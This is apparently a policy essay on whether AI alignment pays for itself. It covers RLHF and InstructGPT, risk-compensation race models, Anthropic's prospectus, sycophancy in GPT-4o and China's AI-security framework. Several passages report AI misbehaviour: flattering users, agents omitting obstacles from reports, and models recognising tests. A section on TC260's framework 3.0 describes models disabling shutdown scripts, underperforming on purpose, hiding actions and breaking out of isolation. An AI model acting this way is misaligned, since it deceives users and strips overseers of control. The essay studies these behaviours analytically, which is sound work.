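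*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences from about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limited how far the model moved from its earlier behaviour, because a model trained too hard on an imperfect score can learn to exploit the score's errors.

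### What the 2022 experiment found

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The two had the same basic design, so human feedback made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions.

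The results on safety were much more mixed.

| What the researchers measured | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Toxic answers when the prompt asked for respect | about 25% fewer |
| Toxic answers without that request | no clear improvement |
| Toxic answers when the prompt asked for toxicity | many more |
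| Social bias | no significant improvement |

InstructGPT was better at doing what its user asked, whether the user wanted a respectful answer or an abusive one. Ouyang and colleagues thought that following harmful requests might be the models' greatest limitation. A paying customer would have noticed a large improvement, but anyone the customer wanted to harass would have been worse off.

The method also needed relatively little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does a thousand trillion operations a second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

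RLHF made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English, a loss of performance that researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in recovered much of the loss, and the new model beat GPT-3 on one test of common-sense reasoning. It still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

The researchers acknowledged that working on current models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. RLHF depends on raters who can recognise a good answer. If they can't, the reward model learns to favour answers that look good, whether or not they are. Even on ordinary requests, the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and a rater may prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

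### Post-training in 2026

Developers now use RLHF as one part of post-training, everything they do to a model after it has learned to predict text. They still begin by training the model to imitate good answers, but other AI models write many of those answers. AI models following written principles also make many of the comparisons that contractors used to make. Some methods train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

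The last kind of training has become very important for reasoning and for agents that carry out long tasks. It avoids the problem of easily impressed raters, but only where a reliable check exists. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but it can't as easily confirm that the code is what the customer needed or that the model didn't find a way round the tests. Human judgement still matters for tone, for refusing dangerous requests and for work with no single right answer. Companies keep most details of these mixtures secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effort goes to safety.

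### Can alignment pay for itself?

GPT-3 had been available to paying customers for about two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. RLHF was only part of the reason, since ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3 and a free, convenient chat window. But RLHF helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use and less likely to produce output that would embarrass OpenAI, and other leading developers adopted the technique too.

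AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, uses this history to make a political argument. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, argues that the alignment tax can be negative, because a model that reliably does what people want is a better product. Rosenblatt compares alignment with the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed its designers as naive for wanting a light, agile aircraft, but the F-16 outfought heavier ones, and air forces around the world bought it for its performance. Similarly, AI companies use RLHF because they would fall behind without it, whether or not they care about alignment.

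The essay recommends that the US government support neglected alignment research with grants and DARPA-style programmes that fund many risky projects. It also proposes AI agents that do alignment research, as well as computing credits and preferential contracts for companies that use the best alignment methods. Data centres on federal land would have to reserve part of their computing power for "capability-friendly alignment R&D". AE Studio does this kind of research and would be an obvious candidate for the grants.

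Rosenblatt lists ten recent papers as evidence, but not all of them concern safety. *Aligner* (2024) does, at least in part. It trains a small model to correct a larger model's answers, and Rosenblatt reports that this made the larger model more helpful, harmless and honest.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) is about general performance. It improves models' mathematics by training them to find faults in wrong solutions instead of copying right ones. The training needed about 50,000 examples and an hour, while competing methods needed 140 times as much. The gain is impressive, but being better at mathematics doesn't necessarily mean that a model pursues better goals.

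By contrast, the third paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), shows that RLHF on its own reduces some of a model's abilities. It averages the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which keeps most of the alignment with little loss of ability. Four of the ten papers on the list measure success on mathematics, common-sense questions or planning. Together they are good evidence that techniques related to alignment can improve products, but weaker evidence that a model can be made safe without losing ability.

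Whether the tax is negative also depends on what one compares the aligned model with. In an invented example, a raw model scores 40 on usefulness, then 70 after training to be both helpful and harmless, so alignment seems to have added 30 points. But the model might have scored 72 if the developer had trained it only to be helpful. In that case, training for harmlessness lowered the score by two points, and a company that cares only about sales would prefer to skip it. A reader of AE Studio's earlier essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, made this objection, and it seems right. Comparing a current product with its raw version would overstate the gain in the same way. To measure the tax on a model released in 2026, its developer would have to train a second version only to be helpful and publish the difference.

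Another reader pointed out that alignment work can make today's models more useful on average while safe transformative AI remains harder to build than the dangerous kind. AE Studio agreed and said it aimed to find techniques so useful that even "greedy capitalists" would have to adopt them, along with the safety they bring.

Many alignment researchers are comfortable with the overlap. In an AE Studio survey of more than a hundred of them, about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with some probability of advancing capabilities, according to *The case for a negative alignment tax*. But "some probability" could mean one in a million, so a researcher could disagree with the statement and still be quite worried about speeding AI up.

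### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, still defended this research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In Christiano's view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to train it on people's judgements of what it does, perhaps made with AI help. This could fail if people can't foresee the consequences of the system's actions, or if the system behaves well only until it can do serious harm. But many of the more ambitious methods meant to fix these problems also learn from expensive human judgements, so somebody first had to make such learning practical. Christiano also warned against counting every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment.

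On RLHF's effect on the pace of AI, Christiano wrote that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it anyway. Holding it back, he added, might have let unused abilities build up in AI models until developers released them in a more abrupt jump.

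One commenter found the first claim baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. A later comment cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had behaved erratically and which the commenter guessed had not been trained with RLHF. The InstructGPT experiment provides firmer evidence. Raters preferred its RLHF model about 73% of the time to one that had only imitated good answers. That is a larger gap than "nearly as well" suggests, though test preferences can't be used to estimate how many customers a company would lose without RLHF.

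The two sides were closer on the effect of the money. The commenter put AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. A reply estimated that this would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, and put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The commenter thought the extra money might matter three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly to the most advanced systems. That would raise the estimate of a week or two to ten weeks at most. These figures are guesses multiplied by other guesses, and they largely leave out the possibility that ChatGPT made the companies race harder.

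Another objection is that RLHF hides the problem it was meant to solve. It trains models to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, so a model with a serious hidden fault will look better after training than before. When a critic made this point, AE Studio replied that without such training, models would readily explain to anyone how to make anthrax. Both points seem correct. RLHF makes present systems more dependable where people can check their behaviour, but it also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of how a system will act where people can't check.

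If Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway excuses the researchers from blame for speeding up AI, it also takes away much of their credit for making AI safer. His defenders can answer that developing it earlier, and with safety in mind, still made a difference. That is plausible, but the difference is then a head start of a few years.

### When cheaper safety buys more speed

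A safety method can work as intended and still leave the world no safer, because people who feel safer take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers with seat belts may drive a little faster, which usually offsets some but not all of the benefit. Companies in a race have a stronger reason to take more risks, since a rival may win if they don't.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of this, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web tool. In the model, each level of safety has a maximum performance that a company can reach. A breakthrough in safety raises these maximums, so a company can either keep the performance it planned with less risk, or accept the same risk and build something more powerful.

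An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Two companies each have a careful version and a fast version of a new AI system. Winning the market is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The fast version always beats the careful one, and if both companies choose the same version, each is equally likely to win. Only the winner's system spreads widely enough to cause a disaster. The probability of one is 2% if the winning system is the careful version and 40% if it is the fast one.

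If both companies are careful, each expects 0.98 × 70 = 68.6, where 70 is the average of 100 and 40. A company that switched to the fast version would win for certain but expect only 0.6 × 100 = 60, so neither switches. Now suppose a breakthrough halves both risks. Each company expects 69.3 if both stay careful, but 80 if it alone switches, so one company switches. The other expects 32 if it stays careful and 56 if it follows, so it follows. The chance of disaster has risen from 2% to 20%, and each company's expected payoff has fallen from 68.6 to 56.

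| Cut in both risks | Risk of careful version | Risk of fast version | Payoff if both stay careful | Payoff from switching | Version released | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 40% | 68.6 | 60 | careful | 2% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 36% | 68.7 | 64 | careful | 1.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 20% | 69.3 | 80 | fast | 20% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 2% | 69.9 | 98 | fast | 2% |
| 97.5% | 0.05% | 1% | 70.0 | 99 | fast | 1% |

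The example assumes that the companies start out careful. If each had expected the other to rush, both would have released the fast version from the beginning, and the same breakthrough would have cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 20%.

Trager's model has a similar result. A safety improvement always lowers risk when companies are already at a performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive, because they can't use the safety gain to increase performance. Safety research therefore helps most when companies are reckless. Companies that have been holding back may use the whole gain to increase performance, which leaves risk unchanged. Risk then falls only if the improvement is large enough to bring them to the boundary.

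In Trager's model, risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. Risk rises more easily in the invented example, partly because it offers only two versions, so the companies have to jump from one to the other. Real companies can often adjust in smaller steps, although deciding whether to release a new kind of system may be a jump.

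*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found such jumps in a model of two rival states. In one version with fairly low hostility, both states use the most powerful technology they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both wait. Safety research that reduces the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

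Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements are more likely to reduce total risk when the rivals are more hostile, because very hostile rivals will take the risk anyway. In the invented example, if coming second were worth nothing, being careful together would be worth 49 and switching to rushing would be worth 60 even before the breakthrough. The companies would already be rushing, so halving the risk would halve the chance of disaster. RLHF and its successors may therefore do the most good in very hostile races, which are the ones safety researchers most want to avoid.

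### What the 2026 studies add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare how long three AI companies would take to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this example, they take 18 months if they race and 69 months if they all follow a common rule on how much computing power to use for making AI more capable.

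The racing companies use 5% of their computing power for safety and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would fall to 53.6% if every company had to use 25% for safety, and to 4.1% under the common rule on speed. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. The differences between these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves. They suggest that using five times as much computing power for safety may achieve far less than an agreement to slow down, but this comparison depends heavily on the assumption that time spent waiting produces useful safety knowledge.

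Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model the companies keep racing. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two companies race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. Safety research that lowers the apparent risk could therefore lead an industry to race indefinitely when it otherwise would not.

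These models assume that people respond to risk in a calculated way, but an experiment with human players gives some reason to doubt this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

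The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though that result was statistically weaker.

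The failed prediction is mildly encouraging about risk compensation. If people are no more reckless at 60% than at 90%, a safety improvement of that size keeps its full benefit. But the players risked only their own winnings, and a company's board may study the odds more carefully than a volunteer in an online game. The opponent's influence is less encouraging, because one company taking the risk may lead others to take it too, whatever the odds.

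### What a government should pay for

By 2026 a government grant for ordinary RLHF would fund little work that companies wouldn't do anyway, so it would mostly save OpenAI or Google money. Rosenblatt's argument therefore weakens its own case for subsidies, because companies have good reason to pay for alignment methods that make their products more competitive.

The early history of RLHF gives Rosenblatt a partial answer. In 2017, researchers used the method to teach simulated robots to do backflips, which nobody was selling as a product. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, and Google, which owned DeepMind, could afford research without an immediate product. Safety concerns helped motivate the invention, and commercial demand paid for most of the expansion five years later. A government could reasonably fund methods at the earlier stage and leave the later one to companies. It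 would have to choose without knowing which methods will become profitable, and some of its successes would speed up AI as well as make it safer.

Public money also has more effect on the parts of alignment that customers don't value. In the example of the three scores, a company has good reason to pay for the rise from 40 to 72, but no good reason to give up the last two points for harmlessness. A government could fund research that shrinks this loss, or require its contractors to measure it. Otherwise companies can relabel product improvements as alignment research, and officials may not notice if they read only the titles of grant applications.

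Computing credits are riskier than grants tied to a specific problem. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors are alike, cheaper computing makes them safer only if safety improves faster than performance as spending grows. If performance improves faster, the discount makes a disaster more likely. A government that wants to subsidise safety with computing power would need to prevent companies from training stronger models with the subsidised chips or with other chips that the credits free up.

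The government may also be one of the competitors. An army that follows the Pentagon's speed-first strategy of January 2026 is probably close to its own performance boundary in the areas where it already uses AI. Better alignment should reduce accidents there. The same research could also persuade commanders to start using systems they now avoid because of distrust, such as fully autonomous weapons.

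## What business customers pay for when they buy trustworthy AI

AI companies will pay for the kinds of alignment their customers value, so a government that wants to fund the rest has to know what customers value. Anthropic is a good company to examine because it sells mostly to businesses, presents safety as part of what it offers, and published its accounts in October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

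### Who buys Claude

According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and none of it came from advertising.

Businesses probably bring in about four fifths or more of Anthropic's revenue. A Chinese analysis, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, splits first-half revenue into $13.1 billion from customers who pay by use and $3.2 billion from subscriptions. Subscriptions include company plans, so individual subscribers bring in less than 20%. The business share is an estimate because the accounts don't give an exact figure and some customers who pay by use are independent developers.

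Many of these businesses are large. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million in the year to September. Much of the revenue comes without a long-term commitment. These buyers can afford to test a model thoroughly and can leave if it disappoints them.

It is hard to tell whether business customers chose Anthropic for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on these customers. But a bank may pay for a coding agent because it is clever, dependable, or both, and the revenue is the same in each case. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) blames the slowdown in growth to 45% in the third quarter mainly on the quality of the models. Users had disliked several of Anthropic's releases, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Price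 matters too. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

### What safety earns and what it costs

Anthropic's safety reputation helps it hire. According to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), many employees joined for the safety mission, and the company warns investors that morale could fall and people could leave if they feel it isn't living up to that mission. Losing a few dozen of the best researchers could be very expensive for a business with 5,300 staff and $16 billion in half-yearly revenue.

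The costs are easier to see. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At that rate, perfect enforcement would have cost it $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in first-half revenue, though not every violation is a safety matter. Franzen notes that some contracts with outside evaluators expose the company to unlimited liability for certain claims. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that its dispute with the Pentagon may also lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

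Delaying a release is probably the largest cost. Azhar (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models at most six months old. Revenue grew by about $5 billion between the second and third quarters. If new models brought in most of that growth, delaying one by three months to study a worrying test result could cost billions of dollars. Sharma (2026) therefore advises investors in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. An independent trust will generally choose a majority of the board, which may help, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

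Shareholders' financial interest in preventing a catastrophe is also limited. Anthropic tells them that the losses from one could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover. Suppose the company is worth $2 trillion, the top of the range in press reports about the share sale, and a catastrophe would cost the world $20 trillion. A research project that cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $20 billion to the world. Shareholders can't lose more than their $2 trillion, so the project is worth at most $2 billion to them. If it costs $5 billion, they are better off without it. The directors of a public benefit corporation may fund it anyway, against the shareholders' financial interest.

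### What a customer can check, and what it can't

A business can find out fairly quickly whether a model follows instructions. To test whether the model resists manipulation, the business can, for example, hide a false order in an email and see whether the model obeys it. It can also delete a file that an agent needs and check whether the agent admits in its report that it got stuck.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the two new models scored about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they failed more often than it did to mention an obstacle that had blocked the job, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, removed much of the problem. Customers who rely on an agent's reports lose money when those reports omit such obstacles, so OpenAI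 has a strong commercial reason to measure and fix this fault.

Rare disasters, by contrast, are hard for a customer to measure from its own use. Suppose one model does something disastrous once in 10 million tasks and another once in 100 million, and a customer runs a million tasks a year. The chance of a year without a disaster is 90% with the first model and 99% with the second, so such a year is almost no evidence of which model the customer bought. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10 million, the customer would need about 30 million tasks without a disaster, which would take 30 years.

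A developer with a thousand such customers would see about 100 disasters a year from the worse model and 10 from the better one, so it could tell the models apart, but only after the damage was done. It would also have to keep records of what its customers' agents did, and some customers will object to that. This arithmetic holds only if failures are random. A model that misbehaves only when it has an unusual opportunity, or believes nobody is watching, could have a perfect record until one of those conditions arises.

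Economists call a quality that buyers can't judge even after using a product a credence quality, and buyers of such products depend on experts. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring. A customer who had read only the public version would have been more reassured than METR was.

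If METR is right, the safety of Anthropic's products in such situations depends on a limitation that customers are paying the company to remove. In the passages Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that Anthropic has always neglected ordinary chatbot errors in favour of distant catastrophes, and has used a "veneer of safety" in its marketing. The complaint about ordinary errors is the one customers can act on themselves.

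### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Customers can also reward a trait that harms them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It praised poor ideas, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

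OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a small change in the mix of rewards can make a model more flattering. A frank answer scores 6 on the main reward and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 5.9 to 5.3. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 5.9 to 5.7, and training pushes the model towards flattery although the main reward hasn't changed.

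OpenAI's standard test results looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the test results and the user trial and released the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

A business might be harder to flatter than a person at home, since it can check whether the code runs or the invoice was paid. Advice is harder to check. An executive who asks whether to acquire a competitor may not learn for years whether the answer was good, and will probably enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant. Charging by use creates a different temptation for the seller, because an agent that takes twice as many steps can bring in twice the revenue, at least until the customer compares bills.

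### Safety scores that rise with capability

Buyers who can't test a model for safety may look at its published safety scores instead. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, mostly linked to the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, examined whether such scores measured anything separate from general ability. They called their paper *Safetywashing*, after "greenwashing", the use of doubtful environmental claims to market products.

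The researchers first collected dozens of language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine these results into a single capability score for each model. The scores captured about three quarters of the variation in the results. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is the exact reverse.

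For chat models, scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS each had a correlation of about .8 with general capability. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and ETHICS tests whether a model can predict people's moral judgements. A company could therefore have reported progress on both just by training a larger model. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation between capability and safety was nearly −.9, so more capable models tended to be more dangerous. One measure of calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation with capability of only about .2.

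A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Someone who gets a correct answer about a drug interaction is safer, whatever made the model correct. The study focused on additionality, because a funder has little reason to pay for research aimed at raising a score that rises with every new model.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and others, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure to lie, and checked whether the answers conflicted. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. So researchers can build a safety test that a model doesn't pass just by being larger. Such a test still may not reveal how a model behaves outside it, particularly now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

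### Does anyone pay for interpretability?

Interpretability would be valuable to a buyer if it could show what a model will do in situations that no test covers. Anthropic is one of the main sponsors of interpretability research, but it earns its revenue from model usage and subscriptions, so customers don't buy this research separately.

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, tries to sell interpretability. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, though that reflects the sales they hope for rather than the sales it has made. In 2025 Goodfire described work with the Japanese internet company Rakuten, in which small classifiers read a model's internal state to detect personal information in messages. People can check the results by reading a sample of the messages and counting the names and addresses the classifiers missed. The case shows some demand for interpretability as a cheaper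 way to do a job that people can check, but it isn't evidence that companies will pay to find out what goals a model has learned.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also cited its decision in February to drop its promise to pause development unilaterally if necessary. By 24 November more than a thousand people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

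Anthropic's prospectus supports the first charge, at least on Mowshowitz's reading. He describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Anthropic had answered the second charge months before the statement. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Kaplan argued that one company's pause wouldn't make the world safer if the rest of the industry kept going, and presented the new policy as a renewed commitment to safety. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone. Competitors can overtake a company that pauses, but they can use the results of its safety research, so the argument is a weaker excuse for underspending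 on that research.

Anthropic's revenue gives little sign that a large group of businesses valued its promise to pause enough to leave when the company dropped it. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. If many customers had been paying for the promise, dropping it should have hurt sales. Better products could have hidden some loss, and Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon in the month it dropped the promise may have won it admirers.

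### Would a national reputation change what a government funds?

A government might want its whole AI industry to be known for trustworthy products. Each company has too little reason to protect that reputation, because its competitors share the benefit, and one company's scandal can make all of them lose sales abroad. The government taxes them all, so it has more reason than any one company to pay to protect the reputation.

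American pork is an encouraging precedent. Several European countries banned it around 1880 because they feared trichinosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. No single meatpacker could restore foreigners' confidence in the whole trade. Congress set up federal inspection in 1890 and 1891, including microscopic examination of pork for export, and Germany lifted its ban in 1891.

The inspectors already had a microscope that could find the worm, but much of AI safety has no equivalent yet. A government that wants to sell trustworthy AI abroad has a commercial reason to fund research into better tests, including ones that a model can't recognise as tests. Companies may underfund this research, partly because a good test might reveal flaws in their own products.

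The commercial case for research on making superhuman systems safe is much weaker. The research won't bring a country extra sales until foreign buyers can tell that its models are safer than its rivals' models. The government would still want to avoid a catastrophe that destroyed its AI industry's reputation, but such a catastrophe would probably damage trust in every country's AI, so competitors would also benefit from preventing it.

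## China's policy of pairing AI development with security

A government that wants its whole AI industry to be known for trustworthy products needs a policy that treats safety and growth as one project. China has officially had such a policy for years. Its leaders tell officials to pursue development and security together, and they have applied this principle to AI in many documents. It is harder to find out what research the policy funds, partly because the Chinese word for security has such a broad meaning.

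### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It appears on warning signs at building sites and in the name of the Ministry of State Security. Translators usually pick one English word, though Ding, in *ChinAI #343*, writes "safety/security". TC260, the standards committee that writes much of China's guidance on AI risk, is called a "cybersecurity" committee in English, and its best-known guidance is called the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Both Chinese names use *anquan*.

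Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* traces the pairing of security with development to a speech Xi Jinping gave in 2014. The National Security Law of the following year made political security, which in practice means the Communist Party's hold on power, the foundation of national security. It also counted sustainable economic development as part of national security, so development is both paired with *anquan* (safety or security) and part of it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds sovereignty. An official who wants an AI system to be *anquan* may therefore want it not to crash a car, leak data, depend on a foreign company or criticise the Party.

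China's tests for chatbots combine several of these meanings. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for developers to check. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include spreading pornography and inciting people to overthrow the state. Only two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The same training enforces both the safety rules and the political ones, the overlap Ball and Hackemann warned about.

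This makes Chinese safety spending hard to count. A grant for AI *anquan* might pay for a better political filter, protection against hackers, or research on models that deceive their supervisors, and the grant's title may not show which.

### From the Politburo to the five-year plan

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior leaders, held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the state news agency's summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". He wanted officials to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". But only one of the summary's six paragraphs on the speech is mainly about risk.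 Most of the others cover chips, data, industry and talent, and how to "win superiority in the field of AI".

TC260 published the second version of its framework that September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives the regulator's stated aim as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem". The drafters now acknowledged that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The following month, Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this acknowledgement significant but the technical remedies "unsatisfying", because the framework proposed only to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others.

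The five-year plan for 2026–30, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, carries more weight because it shapes budgets and officials' careers. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, examines all of the plan's 30 references to AI. The previous plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly. The new one calls for "full AI lifecycle risk management" and repeats Xi's 2025 wording on monitoring, warning and emergency response almost exactly. It also proposes "exploring pathways towards AGI development" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Yet its only examples of dangers are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", which already happen and don't require a system that people can't check.

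The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out in September and goes much further. One of its boxes describes what it calls unexpected autonomous behaviour. According to industry reports, some models kept working after an order to shut down by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised a test and performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The box names no company, but OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may escape human prediction and control.

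The same framework lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software. It also lists the output of illegal information. The framework treats both a model that resists being switched off and a country that refuses to sell China chips as threats to *anquan*.

### Who pays for the research

None of these official texts gives a funding figure for safety research. The most concrete figures come from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main state funder of basic research, which runs a programme on explainable and general AI. The programme's premise is that deep learning, the method behind today's models, is not robust, is hard to explain and depends too heavily on data. In its first years, the programme offered roughly 800,000 yuan (about $110,000) for a three-year exploratory project and about 3 million yuan (about $420,000)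 for a larger four-year one.

The larger grant comes to little more than $100,000 a year, compared with up to $1.5 million for a one-year AI Forge project. The real gap is smaller, because Chinese researchers cost less and the foundation's figures leave out overheads. But the grant's four years, like MURI's five, give researchers time for riskier work. The programme also funds theory, including research into why deep learning works, which a buyer who needed results quickly would probably skip. It also supports new uses of AI in science, so its total budget would overstate its spending on safety research, even loosely defined.

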